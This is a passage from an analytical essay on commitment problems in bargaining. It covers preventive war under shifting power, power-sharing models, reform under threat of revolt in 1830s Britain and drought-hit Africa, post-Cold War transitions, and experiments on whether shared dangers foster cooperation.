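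No split satisfies both countries when 2f(1 − d) > d, where f is the amount by which striking first raises a country's chance of winning. Powell showed that this is the same problem as the expected recovery. A country that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which would lower its own chance of winning from 65% to 35%, a shift of 30 points, as in the epidemic. If the advantage of striking first were 10 points instead of 15, a first strike would be worth only 48 to each country, and they could settle.

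A disaster could create such an advantage by destroying warning systems or stranding an army away from its border, even if neither country's long-term strength changes.

Concessions can also shift power. A country short of food might offer land in exchange for grain, but the land could make its neighbour stronger and lead to further demands. Fearon found in an unpublished 1996 paper that this risk need not make a country fight over the first concession. If each small piece of land changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the stronger side can keep making demands just small enough that the other would rather give way than fight.

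The result changes if one piece of land, such as the only mountain pass between the two countries, matters much more than the rest. If the side losing land controls the offers and war destroys 20% of the prize, the pass has to change the odds of winning by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain. If the side demanding land controls the offers, even a small change in the odds can lead to war between very patient rivals. Powell mentions Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in 1967 as places whose transfer would have changed the military balance.

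The power shift that causes a war can take place inside one of the countries. Suppose two equally strong countries have a joint income of 100 units, and war would destroy 20% of it. One country's government gets 80% of its country's share while in office but only 20% if it loses power. It has a 40% chance of staying in office if it makes peace and an 80% chance if it fights and wins. Its country as a whole would be better off accepting anything above 40 units than fighting. But the government needs about 62 units to prefer peace, and the other country will concede at most 60.

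This version of Powell's argument is relevant to a government that expects a disaster to reduce its power. The opposition could prevent war by guaranteeing the government a share of later income, but it cannot make that guarantee binding.

### Bargaining over power itself

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asked why the side that expects to grow stronger doesn't agree to grow less. In the epidemic example, the stricken country could limit its recovery to 45% instead of 50%. It could then win only 36 units a year by fighting, so it could credibly leave the rival 64, as much as the rival would get by attacking now. The stricken country would keep 36, more than the 16 it would get from an immediate war.

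Chadefaux's model has two rounds of bargaining. In each, an offer divides both the disputed territory and the military resources that determine who would win a war. If the resources can be divided finely and have no other use, the sides never fight, however large or fast the expected shift in power. On this argument, shifting power causes war only when something prevents the sides from reaching a bargain over power.

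States have often made such bargains. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of five countries when Britain feared that the faster-growing American navy would overtake its own. To carry it out, they destroyed 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. After the Second World War, the European Coal and Steel Community put industries essential to warfare under a common authority that could monitor its members and fine them. This allowed Germany to grow while giving France less reason to fear a secret build-up.

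Troop withdrawals can reduce first-strike advantages in a similar way. Chadefaux cites India and Pakistan's withdrawal of troops from their common border in 2002, which eased a crisis that followed an attack on India's parliament. A promise to withdraw troops is easier to check than a promise about how a stronger country will behave later.

But a bargain over power isn't always fair. Russia's victories against Turkey in the late 1760s alarmed Austria, and the first partition of Poland helped restore the balance of power by compensating Austria with Polish territory. Russia and Austria avoided a war with each other at Poland's expense. A country weakened by disaster could be compensated, as Austria was, or it could lose territory in a bargain between other countries, as Poland did.

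Chadefaux gives several reasons why these negotiations can fail. Training, morale and knowledge are hard to hand over. Some weapons can't be divided into small enough amounts, and a country's first nuclear weapon may change its position all at once. Countries can also turn civilian wealth into military power, and Chadefaux doubts, for example, that China would accept slower economic growth just to reassure its neighbours.

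This last difficulty is serious after a catastrophe, because a country recovering from famine needs farms, roads and healthy adults, all of which would also help it fight. It could agree to rebuild its ports before its navy, but asking it to leave its population hungry would do almost as much harm as the threat this was meant to prevent.

Unequal patience creates another problem when the things being divided are also sources of power. A declining state that cares greatly about the future wants large concessions before its position weakens. A rising state that cares mainly about the present is reluctant to make them. Chadefaux found that this can cause war even when power changes smoothly with territory, a condition that keeps the peace in Fearon's model when both sides are equally patient. Hunger could produce this combination by leaving the stricken side unable to wait while its rival still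 can.

If the stricken country limits its army to reassure one neighbour, it becomes weaker against a third country. In Chadefaux's simplified three-country model, that weakness can harm it more than fighting the first neighbour would. Chadefaux left out alliances, which might solve the problem, to keep the model manageable.

Domestic politics can also defeat an agreement, and leaders who keep their word may have successors who do not. In 1930 someone tried to assassinate the Japanese prime minister Osachi Hamaguchi, who had signed the London naval agreement. Many right-wing politicians and the army regarded his signature as treason.

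### When states choose to grow stronger in secret

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro made a different objection in *Known Unknowns* (2014), arguing that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments rather than economic growth. A state can choose not to arm if it knows that arming would lead its rival to attack. If the rival can observe the decision perfectly, the threat of preventive war is enough to keep the peace.

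In the epidemic example, suppose the stricken country will stay at a 20% chance of winning unless it starts a weapons programme, which would raise its chance to 50% next year. If the two countries split the savings from peace equally, the stricken country gets 26 units a year without the programme. Starting the programme openly would provoke a war worth only 16 units to it, so it does better to remain weak.

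A secret programme could bring the country 50 units a year, which gives it a reason to cheat. The rival has to act on suspicion. An immediate attack is worth 64 units a year to the rival, while peace is worth 74 if the country is not arming and only 50 if it is. A very patient rival would attack if it thought the chance of a secret programme was above about 42%, so it might attack a country that had no programme.

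Debs and Monteiro concluded that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming. Their main example was the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. In their account, war comes from a possible power shift combined with imperfect information, so inspections can help prevent it by showing whether a country is arming, which a promise alone cannot do.

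This is a strong objection to treating every power shift as an outside event. It applies less to the early recovery from a plague or earthquake, because people will try to regain their health and rebuild their homes whatever a rival threatens. Rebuilding an army is more of a choice. Inspectors could help if they could tell military from civilian reconstruction, but the two often use the same factories, roads and fuel. Rapid growth in AI capability raises a similar problem.

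Powell questions how often power shifts are large enough to satisfy his condition. In his later chapter, he notes that a side hit by an economic shock can move resources from consumption to its army. A large loss of income may therefore cause only a small loss of military strength. This also makes the expected recovery in strength smaller, though moving the resources lowers the population's standard of living.

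### Tests of the commitment problem

Historical examples give conflicting impressions of how common these wars are. Chadefaux quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. He also cites the political scientist Dan Reiter's finding that states almost never start wars because they fear an imminent attack. These claims concern different motives, since a state can fear long-term decline without expecting an attack soon.

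Chadefaux points out that the rarity of such wars is weak evidence against the theory. States may negotiate over their forces before a crisis, or decide not to build weapons that would provoke a neighbour. A list of wars leaves out the cases where states avoided war in these ways. But this argument makes the theory harder to test, because both war and peace can seem to fit it.

In the laboratory experiments reported in *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017), Kai Quek had participants bargain under different conditions to separate the effects of private information from those of a commitment problem. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict. When power was going to shift, private information made no significant difference to how often participants fought.

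This experiment is the cleanest evidence that shifting power can itself cause bargaining to fail, because the experimenter controlled the conditions and so a history of hatred or an aggressive government could not explain the difference. The results also agree with Tingley's finding that a longer future led to more wasteful outcomes when players' relative strength changed. But because the experiment imposed the shift, it tests Fearon's and Powell's mechanism, not Chadefaux's claim that real states can prevent such shifts by bargaining. The stakes were also far lower than for a state that could be conquered, since participants could lose only some money.

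Statistical studies can examine real wars, but they have to measure how leaders expected power to shift. The power a country later achieved is a misleading measure, because a war may have changed it. Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson tried to solve this in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) by estimating future shifts from information available beforehand. They found that larger expected shifts made preventive war more likely.

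Statistical forecasts of countries' strength come closer to the theory than a comparison of their strength before and after a war, but they still can't isolate the commitment problem as an experiment can. A fast-growing country may make new demands or frighten its neighbours for other reasons, and a forecast may differ from what leaders believed at the time. Forecasts are also of little use for a country that has just lost much of its population or industry, because the disaster may have broken the trends they depend on.

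## Uncertainty about who will govern, and lessons from regime changes

When a disaster disrupts the trends that people use to forecast power, factions may not know who will be stronger in ten years. This can help them compromise. A faction that expects to grow weaker has a reason to attack now, but a faction that could end up either weak or strong has a reason to insure itself by agreeing to share power.

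### Insurance before the election

Suppose two parties have even odds of winning an election, and the winner will decide how to divide one unit of public money between them. Each party's satisfaction is the square root of its share, so the first half of the money is worth more to it than the second. If the winner takes everything, each party's expected satisfaction is 0.5. If they agree beforehand to split the money equally, each party's satisfaction is about 0.707 whoever wins.

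Both parties can also gain from an agreement when the odds are uneven. A party with an 80% chance of winning expects a utility of 0.8 from the gamble, the same as from a guaranteed 64% of the money. Its rival expects 0.2, the same as from a guaranteed 4%. Both therefore prefer any agreement that gives the favourite between 64% and 96%.

After the election, the winner can honor the agreement and get 0.707, or break it and take 1. The agreement protected the winner against a defeat that didn't happen, and the winner must now give the other side what it promised. Unless someone can enforce the agreement, the winner's only reason to honor it is that it may lose a later election.

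### When the winner keeps sharing

Now suppose the parties divide one unit every period and have a discount factor δ of 0.8. If the party in power ever takes more than half, whoever holds power takes everything in every later period.

Equal sharing gives each party 0.707 per period. A party that takes everything gets 1 now and, if each later election has even odds, expects 0.5 in every later period. Its discounted average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so it does better by sharing.

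The result changes if the party in power wins 90% of elections. Let P be the discounted total for the party in power once sharing has ended, and N the total for the party out of power:

- P = 1 + 0.8(0.9P + 0.1N)
- N = 0.8(0.1P + 0.9N)

Solving these gives P of about 3.89. Multiplying by 0.2 gives an average of 0.778 per period, which is more than 0.707, so the party in power takes everything.

| Chance that the party in power stays | Average from grabbing everything | Does equal sharing last at δ = 0.8? | Lowest δ at which it lasts |
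|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.561 | Yes | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.600 | Yes | 0.59 |
| 90% | 0.778 | No | 0.88 |
| 100% | 1.000 | No | None |

When δ is 0.8, equal sharing breaks down if the party in power has more than about an 82% chance of staying there. Before the first election, both parties prefer equal sharing in every row of the table, because a future of grabbing is worth only 0.5 to each of them. But in the bottom two rows, they know that whoever wins will break the agreement.

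The parties could still agree to a less equal split. When the party in power has a 90% chance of staying, a split of about 72 to 28 in its favour is just enough to stop it from taking the rest. This gives each party an average of 0.689 over periods in and out of power, not much less than equal sharing would.

All of this depends on diminishing returns. If each party valued money in proportion to its amount, sharing equally would be worth 0.5 and grabbing would be worth 0.6, even at 50-50 odds. Tomasik's paperclip and staple factions would then have no reason to insure each other.

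### Models of alternating power

Dixit, Grossman and Gul (2000), in *The dynamics of political compromise*, studied a version of this problem in which the ruling party's strength also varies while it governs, as when a landslide majority shrinks to a narrow one. They assumed that the party in power can divide the surplus as it likes, and looked for the most efficient divisions that neither party would want to break.

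They found that a governing party's share depends on its present strength and on whether it was stronger earlier in the same spell in power. Suppose a party wins a landslide and will take everything unless it gets 70%. Its rival could concede the full amount at once, but with diminishing returns it loses less by spreading the concession over several years. The party therefore keeps a large share after its majority shrinks, even though it could no longer demand one.

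Dixit and colleagues also found that supermajority rules, which are meant to restrain the party in power, can reduce compromise. In the example above, suppose a party needs two-thirds of the seats to divide the money alone, each party has a 10% chance of getting them in any period, and otherwise the two must split the money equally. A party that gets two-thirds and takes everything risks little, because its rival will seldom be able to retaliate. Its average from taking everything is 0.733, compared with 0.6 under simple majority rule. Equal sharing is worth 0.707, so it survives only under simple majority rule.

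The amount of money in these examples doesn't depend on what the parties do. In *Power fluctuations and political economy*, Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2011) modeled groups that must work to produce what they consume. In each period, every group decides how much to produce, and then the group in power decides who consumes it. Groups that expect to lose what they make will produce less. In the best outcome, everyone works the efficient amount and consumes the same amount each period, whoever is in power.

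If the group in power would break that arrangement, then under the best deal that can last, the other groups produce less than is efficient. This lowers total output, but it also leaves the group in power with less to seize, so it is less tempted to do so. A government could lower production this way with taxes that discourage work.

Acemoglu and colleagues proved that the more likely a group is to stay in power, the fewer of these efficient arrangements can last. This contradicts the economist Mancur Olson's well-known argument that a secure ruler is like a bandit who settles in one place and steals less than a roving bandit because he wants his victims to keep producing. Olson's argument assumes that people can reward or punish a ruler only while he rules. But a social group goes on working and consuming after it loses power, so its successors can still reward it for having shared or punish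 it for having grabbed. A group that is unlikely to lose power has less to fear from this.

In his 2017 lecture *Political Compromise*, Acemoglu pointed out that long-lived dictators such as Mobutu, Mugabe and the Duvaliers were among the most corrupt. A few notorious examples are weak evidence, though, and Olson's argument isn't entirely wrong. In the 2009 working-paper version of *Power Fluctuations and Political Economy*, waste still declined when one group happened to hold power for a long time.

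The lecture also gives an example in which more extreme disagreement makes moderate policy easier to sustain. Voters want a policy at 0, party A wants one at a distance a to one side, and party B wants one at a distance b to the other. The voters keep A in office as long as it sets policy at 0, and switch to B for good if it doesn't. A's loss is the square of the distance between the actual policy and the one it wants, so it keeps policy at 0 if the discount factor δ is at least a²/(a + b)². With a = 2 and b = 1, δ has to be at least 0.44. If b is only 0.5, δ has to be at least 0.64, because A loses less when a more moderate rival governs.

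Frequent changes of power may be hard to introduce even when they are useful. Acemoglu and colleagues simulated two groups and compared a 60% chance of staying in power with a 90% chance. Both groups preferred 60% before knowing who would govern first, but they did not always agree once one of them was in power. Even the governing group could be worse off with a secure hold on power if it already had a favourable deal, because its rival would be just as secure after taking over and would then demand a larger share.

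These models leave out threats to the whole system. In *The Economic Origin of Power Alternation*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) added random security shocks that can destroy the regime. Both parties work to produce income, and the governing party divides it between them and decides how much to spend on dealing with the shocks. The opposition will keep working only if it expects payment, and a run of shocks makes the government's promises to pay harder to believe. They concluded that long-run cooperation and survival require a change of power after such a run. One interpretation is that a government which has spent its income on defence can owe the opposition more than it would ever willingly pay, and handing over office lets the opposition take what it is owed when it divides the income.

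All these models assume that people remember who broke an agreement and punish them for it. Agranov, Cotton and Tergiman (2016) tested this in *Persistence of Power* with laboratory committees that repeatedly divided a budget. Participants rewarded and punished one another for past behaviour, and partnerships often lasted from one budget to the next. But committees also tended to keep the same person in charge when the rules allowed it. A leader who stays in power by sharing is less of a danger to compromise than one who stays because nobody can remove him, and the models with fixed odds don't distinguish between the two.

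### Disasters that unsettle or entrench power

The same disaster can therefore help or hurt compromise, depending on how it changes the government's chance of staying in power. Suppose a governing party normally wins 90% of elections, and a badly handled famine reduces this to 50%. In the worked example, equal sharing then becomes possible. If a disaster instead kills or scatters the opposition's supporters, or gives the government emergency powers that it never gives up, the chance may rise from 50% to 90%, and sharing ends.

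Uncertainty about who will govern encourages parties to share power only if they expect the contest to continue. When each side is equally likely to win, sharing requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.59. Parties with an ordinary patience β of 0.8 would stop sharing if the yearly risk of the whole system collapsing exceeded about 27%. A disaster that makes the next election hard to predict therefore helps only if people still expect the election to take place.

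Violent upheaval often ends with one faction firmly in control. Levitsky and Way (2022) found that autocracies born of violent social revolution last unusually long. The Soviet regime lasted 74 years, and Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party ruled for 85. Stalin admitted that any other government would have collapsed after losing as much territory as his did to the German invasion, yet the Soviet regime lasted another half-century. Factions may be least able to make an agreement at the start of a revolution, when they are most uncertain about who will win, and that uncertainty may be gone by the time they could make one.

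### Why a temporary threat can bring lasting reform

Acemoglu and Robinson, who modelled coups by elites trying to regain power, also proposed a theory of why elites give it up. In their theory, a poor majority can sometimes organise a revolt, perhaps during a slump or after a lost war, but cannot stay organised for long. The elite can offer lower taxes or higher wages, but everyone knows it will have no reason to maintain them once the threat of revolt has passed.

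Suppose a revolt would leave the poor with 40 units of income a year and the elite with nothing. The elite can hand over at most 60 units in a year, and does so only when a revolt is possible. Let δ be 0.8. If a revolt is possible now but has only a 10% chance of being possible in any later year, these payments are worth an average of 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 60 = 16.8 units a year to the poor, so they would do better to revolt.

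If a revolt were possible in 90% of later years, the same payments would average 55.2 units. The poor would accept them, because the elite would usually have to keep its word. They would reject the payments if a revolt were possible in fewer than about 58% of years. The elite can therefore stay in charge under a constant threat of revolt, but may have to give up some of its power under a rare one.

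Giving the poor the vote can solve the problem because it lets them set taxes in later years, when they can no longer threaten a revolt. If voting would bring them 45 units a year, they have no reason to revolt, and the elite keeps 55 units instead of losing everything.

This is the same commitment problem that makes an expected recovery lead to war, and Powell (2004) also traced revolutions to it in *The Inefficient Use of Power*. Extending the vote prevents the shift in power that causes the problem, much like the bargains over military strength that Chadefaux described.

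Power-sharing can also fail. The political scientist Jack Paine has shown that giving the opposition more power can help it defend a deal but can also make the deal too dangerous for the ruler, who may refuse to share power even if refusing provokes a revolt. A deal is also harder to reach when the opposition expects to become stronger, because its promises not to take everything are hard to believe.

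### The threat of revolt in Britain, 1830–32

Before 1832, at most 3% of people in England could vote, and large industrial cities such as Manchester had no members of Parliament of their own. The Great Reform Act gave seats to these cities and roughly doubled the electorate. It followed the Swing riots, in which farm labourers burned property and smashed threshing machines across much of the countryside.

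*Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) uses the timing of the riots to test Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. Most of the riots took place between the general elections of 1830 and 1831, and the second election was in effect a referendum on reform, which the Whigs supported and the Tories opposed. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 km of each of England's 244 constituencies.

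Each additional riot raised the share of seats won by the Whigs and their Radical allies by 0.47 percentage points. By this estimate, the riots alone would have raised the reformers' average share from 42.9% to 48.1%. It actually rose to 56.6%. Aidt and Franck attribute about half of the increase to the riots, but 5.2 of 13.7 points is closer to two-fifths. Their other methods gave effects two to five times as large.

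Riots do not seem to have been more common in places that already favoured reform, since the number of riots near a constituency did not predict how it had voted in 1830, before most of the riots took place. The riots also spread along the main roads from the Kent village of Sevenoaks, and using travel time from Sevenoaks to predict the number of riots led to the same conclusion, that nearby riots increased support for reform. Riots between 50 and 75 km away had no clear effect.

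There is therefore good evidence that violence changed votes. It is less clear that voters were making a concession to prevent a revolution, since the labourers who rioted didn't get the vote. The theory can still fit if voters wanted to stop the middle classes from joining the labourers, but this is a different bargain from the one in the basic model.

Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2023), in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, offered another explanation. England outside London had almost no professional police, so landowners bore much of the cost of riots. Many had opposed a police force because they feared the king would control it. Reform gave taxpayers more control over Parliament and, a few years later, over town councils, which made it safer to pay for police. After 1835, towns with riots nearby spent about 35% more per head on their new forces than other towns. That estimate is statistically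 weak, but it suggests some voters wanted reform so that they could suppress future riots.

In both explanations, reform makes a promise believable. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the elite promises the poor that it will keep redistributing income. In the account by Cox and colleagues, the government promises taxpayers that it won't turn the police against them. A crisis can thus produce a lasting compromise between two groups partly at the expense of a third.

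Cox and Saiegh (2022), in *Suffrage Reform and Financial Volatility*, also doubted that the regime was in serious danger. After allowing for events in foreign markets, they found that British government bond prices varied no more than in normal times. This is a reasonable objection, although investors may have stayed calm because they expected Parliament to pass the reform. The prime minister, Lord Grey, told the House of Lords that his principle was "to prevent the necessity for revolution" (quoted in Broadstreet's blog post on the bond study, also titled *Suffrage Reform and Financial Volatility*). Grey had an obvious reason to say this to reluctant lords whether or not he believed it.

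The politicians also had other motives. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize*, studied the House of Commons vote of March 1831, which the reformers won by 302 to 301. Peaceful campaigning and party advantage both affected how members voted. Violence in towns also had some influence, but violence in the countryside had none. So the riots may have frightened rural voters more than members of Parliament.

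### Drought and democracy in Africa

Brückner and Ciccone (2011), in *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity*, looked across sub-Saharan Africa for a general link between temporary crises and reform. They used changes in rainfall to identify temporary losses of income, and found that democratic institutions improved after dry years. A temporary 1% fall in income raised a country's democracy score by 0.9 percentage points.

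In an earlier version of Ciccone and Brückner's paper, which covered 41 countries from 1980 to 2004, a 25% drop in rainfall raised the chance of a transition to democracy over the next two years by about 3 percentage points. This is a small effect for a severe drought, and most droughts would not have led to democracy.

It matters to the theory that droughts are temporary. If incomes fell for good, the poor might be able to threaten a revolt every year, and the elite could satisfy them with regular payments instead of votes. The rainfall results fit this reasoning, but they don't test it fully, because they don't compare temporary losses with permanent ones. They also don't show that elites feared a revolt, since a drought could weaken a government in other ways, such as by leaving it unable to pay its soldiers or supporters.

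Miguel and colleagues linked the same kind of income loss to civil conflict. Both findings could be true, since a crisis that leaves people with less to lose by revolting may lead to reform in one country and war in another. Rainfall stopped predicting African growth after 1999, so the links between rain and both democracy and war are more convincing for the earlier years.

### Poland, South Africa and Croatia

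Three transitions around the end of the Cold War show what can help or prevent an agreement when power is about to change hands.

In Poland, the Communist government and the opposition movement Solidarity negotiated from February to April 1989. They agreed to reserve 65% of the seats in the lower house for the Communists and their allies. Solidarity could compete for the rest and for all the seats in a new Senate. In June, Solidarity won every lower-house seat open to it and 99 of the 100 Senate seats, which neither side had foreseen.

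This uncertainty made the deal easier to accept, since the Communists would probably have refused it if they had known how badly they would do. But the deal did not last. Two small parties allied with the Communists changed sides in August, and Solidarity formed a government. By the end of 1991, Poland had abolished the reserved seats and held fully free elections for president and parliament.

The losers still had reason to accept this because they could win later. The Communists' successors won the parliamentary election of 1993, and their candidate became president in 1995. This resembles the case in the worked example where power changes hands often. Poland's new leaders, like the old ones, had reason to treat the opposition as they would want to be treated if they lost power.

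South Africa's white minority government had no such uncertainty. When it legalised the African National Congress (ANC) in 1990, almost everyone expected the ANC to win any election in which black people could vote, and the government could expect to stay out of power for a long time. Under the insurance argument, the ANC therefore had little reason to share power. Yet the two sides reached an agreement in 1993, amid severe political violence and after talks had repeatedly broken down.

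While it still controlled the army and civil service, the government negotiated guarantees for the period after the election. For up to five years, any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could claim posts in the cabinet, and any party with at least 80 could name a deputy president. The two sides also agreed on principles for the permanent constitution, and a new court had to check that the final text followed them. In 1996 the court rejected the first version and sent it back for changes.

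South Africa's guaranteed cabinet posts had an end date, unlike Lebanon's lasting division of offices among religious communities. When the guarantee expired, the white minority would have less control over the state but would still own much of the country's land and industry. The ANC needed the minority's taxes, skills and investment, so it had a reason to keep its promises even if it expected to keep winning elections.

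Croatia also had a new democratic majority, but the result was war. A nationalist party won the 1990 elections, and Croatia declared independence from Yugoslavia in June 1991. Croatia's Serbs, who had been part of one of several peoples in a large federation, would now be about 12% of the population of a state in which they could never expect to win a national election.

Fearon argued that the Croatian majority could not credibly promise to respect the Serb minority. In 1991 Croatia had barely begun to build an army, and the Serbs had help from the Yugoslav army, but within a few years Croatia would be much stronger. Even if its leaders had sincerely offered the Serbs equal rights, nothing would have stopped them or their successors from withdrawing the offer later. The Serbs therefore had a reason to fight while they had a better chance of winning.

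Croatia did become stronger, and in 1995 its army retook most of the land that Serb forces held. Well over 100,000 Serbs fled. But this doesn't prove Fearon was right about 1991, because four years of war had changed what each side wanted and was willing to do.

South Africa shows that factions can agree even when they are sure who will win, and Croatia shows that an election does not by itself reassure the losers. But three cases can't show how much each condition matters, because the countries differed in too many ways. Poland had no large ethnic minority that feared for its safety, and the Soviet Union had made clear it would not rescue the Communists. South Africa's white population was spread across the country and could not easily form a separate state. Croatia's Serbs were concentrated enough to hold territory, and Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, encouraged them to do so. His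 ambitions might have caused a war even if Croatia could have made a binding promise. None of the three transitions followed a disaster that killed a large part of the population.

A comparison within Croatia removes some of these differences. Serb forces also held eastern Slavonia, a region on the border with Serbia, and in November 1995 their leaders agreed to return it peacefully. The United Nations governed the region with its own troops for two years before handing it over in January 1998. Those troops could protect the Serbs early in the transition, which Croatia's promises alone could not do in 1991. But by 1995 the Serbs had also seen how easily they could lose a war, which gave them another reason to settle.

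## Whether a shared disaster brings opponents together

Foreign troops made it safer for the Serbs of eastern Slavonia to reach a settlement. Opponents may also settle if they share a danger that neither can deal with alone. This common-enemy argument is the main reason to think that a catastrophe could help opponents compromise.

In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik suggested that cooperating against climate change might prepare countries to cooperate on AGI, an idea a correspondent compared to vaccination. But Tomasik called it "extremely speculative" and thought that harm more often leads to further harm, as the First World War led to the Second.

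### What a common danger adds to a deal

Suppose two equally strong factions dispute a valley that yields 100 units a year. Fighting would destroy 10% of the yield, so each expects 45 units from a fight. An even split would give each 50, a gain of 5 over fighting.

Now suppose a river will ruin half the valley unless the factions maintain a levee. Maintaining it takes 5 units a year from each faction and requires labour from both. A fight is then worth 22.5 to each faction and a deal is worth 45, so the gain from compromise rises from 5 to 22.5, even though both factions are poorer.

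The extra gain depends on each side needing the other. If the winner of a fight could maintain the levee alone for 10 units a year, fighting would be worth 40 to each faction, and the gain from compromise would fall back to 5.

A danger may also threaten one side more than the other. Suppose each faction holds land worth 50 units, and a flood would destroy 40 units of the lowland faction's land and 10 of the hill faction's. Without a levee, the lowland faction would keep 10 units and the hill faction 40. With one, they would have 90 units between them after paying for it. If both value units equally, the Nash solution splits the 40 units saved evenly, leaving the lowland faction with 30 and the hill faction with 60. The hill faction ends up richer than it was before the threat, because the lowland faction would lose more without a deal.

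### The boys at Robbers Cave

Tomasik's evidence for the common-enemy argument was an experiment at a summer camp in Oklahoma, reported in *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1954). The researchers divided 22 boys of about 11 into two groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles. The boys had never met and came from similar families. Each group spent several days by itself, and then the two competed in a tournament with prizes only for the winners. They were soon trading insults and raiding each other's cabins.

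Sherif and colleagues first tried simply bringing the groups together for seven shared activities, including a film, several meals and Fourth of July firecrackers. The boys sat apart and jeered, and the last activity, a lunch, became a fight with bread rolls and mashed potato.

The staff then set a series of problems that neither group could solve alone. They cut off the camp's drinking water and piled boulders on the valve. The groups also had to get a broken-down truck moving so that it could fetch food, and pool their money to see a film. The boys cooperated on each task, but at first they went back to quarrelling as soon as it was over. The hostility faded only after several tasks.

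By the end, friendships across the two groups had become much more common. Sherif, in *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict*, reported that boys in one group had chosen almost no friends from the other during the conflict. Afterwards, 23% of their choices were from the other group, as were 36% of the second group's choices. The harshest judgements, such as "all of them are stinkers", fell from 21% to 1.5% of one group's ratings of its opponents, and from 36.5% to 6% of the other's.

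In 1949 Sherif had successfully united rival groups against a third one, but he did not use a common enemy at Robbers Cave. He rejected the method in 1954 because it leads to larger conflicts in the long run. Robbers Cave therefore supports the idea that a water shortage can reconcile opponents. It did not test alliances against another faction, which may only change who is fighting whom.

Later critics questioned how much of the conflict was real. For *The view from the boys*, Perry (2014) interviewed former participants and staff and found that the adults had done much to provoke it. They chose athletic boys because they expected them to be more competitive, and they supplied the matches for burning flags. One of the researchers, O. J. Harvey, told Perry that the staff let the Eagles win the tournament because they feared the homesick boys would want to leave.

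A similar study in 1953 had failed. The boys made friends before the staff divided them, and competition did not turn them into enemies, even after some of the staff pulled down a tent in the hope that one group would blame the other. Platow and Hunter (2014), in *Necessarily collectivistic*, defend Sherif's work but treat this failure as a finding, because it suggests that earlier friendships and a shared identity protect against hostility. Tyerman and Spencer (1983) observed scouts who already knew one another and found that solidarity within their groups fell during camp, although Sherif's theory predicted that it would rise.

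The criticism weakens Sherif's account of how conflicts start more than his account of how they end. After the tournament, the boys stayed hostile through seven meetings and became friendlier only when they had to work together. Still, this was one experiment with two groups, run by adults who wanted a reconciliation. The boys also had nothing lasting to disagree about, since there were no more prizes to win once the tournament was over. Ecologists and welfarists, however, would still want different futures after repairing the water supply.

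### Paying to prevent a disaster

In the laboratory, researchers can control how dangerous a shared threat is. For *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they all lost their remaining money with a probability they knew in advance.

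A fair share was €20, which left each player with €20 if the group succeeded. The table compares this with what players could expect if nobody paid.

| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Kept if everyone pays a fair share | Expected if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

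At a 10% risk, the groups were right not to pay if they cared only about their average earnings. At 90%, success was worth five times as much as doing nothing, yet half the groups failed, most of them narrowly. Each player was tempted to pay a little less and let the others make up the difference.

Letting people talk first can solve this problem if they know how much they have to contribute. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), groups of ten players made non-binding pledges and then bought chips for a common pool. A player's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15.

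If the other nine players each buy 15 chips, the tenth can save €6 by buying none, but then loses the €15, plus 75 cents in payments from the pool. Keeping the pledge is therefore in each player's interest. Groups avoided the loss in 18 of 20 games, and they did just as well when the loss could be anything from €10 to €20.

Cooperation collapsed when the players did not know the threshold. A spinning wheel set it somewhere between 100 and 200 chips after they had paid. Each chip in that range lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to each player. Each player also received the usual 5 cents per chip, so a chip that cost €1 brought the group €2 but its buyer only 20 cents. Players pledged about 16 chips each but bought about 8. Disaster struck all 20 groups, 16 of which had bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding it.

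If the threshold could lie anywhere within a range of R chips, each chip in that range is worth 15/R + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which exceeds its €1 cost only if R is below about 16. Barrett and Dannenberg later tested this kind of prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found that cooperation depended sharply on whether a group's range was narrower or wider than the critical width.

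Other experiments suggest that people cooperate more when they know there is a threshold, even if they don't know where it is, than when they face only gradual damage (*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*). *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that people do worst when they don't know the odds of where the threshold lies, although early signs that others are willing to pay can help.

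So a shared danger promotes cooperation best when it is severe, likely and well understood. Engineers may know the water level at which a dam will fail, but nobody knows exactly how much preparation would prevent the next pandemic. Rival factions may also disagree about the danger itself. These experiments did not allow for that, because the experimenter told everyone the same odds.

Most of these games also treated players as individuals. *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski 2015) described a version in which 18 players formed six "countries" of three. In the full results, which Milinski and his colleagues published in 2016, countries tended to elect selfish representatives, who paid less than their share and relied on fairer players to make up most of the shortfall. Everyone gained from avoiding the disaster, but the selfish representatives and their countries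 gained most, the same kind of advantage that the hill faction has in the valley.

### Earthquakes, floods and civil war

These games are set before a disaster, when cooperation can still prevent it. Afterwards, the survivors may need each other to rebuild, but they also have to divide food, land and foreign aid. Studies of what happens next have produced conflicting results.

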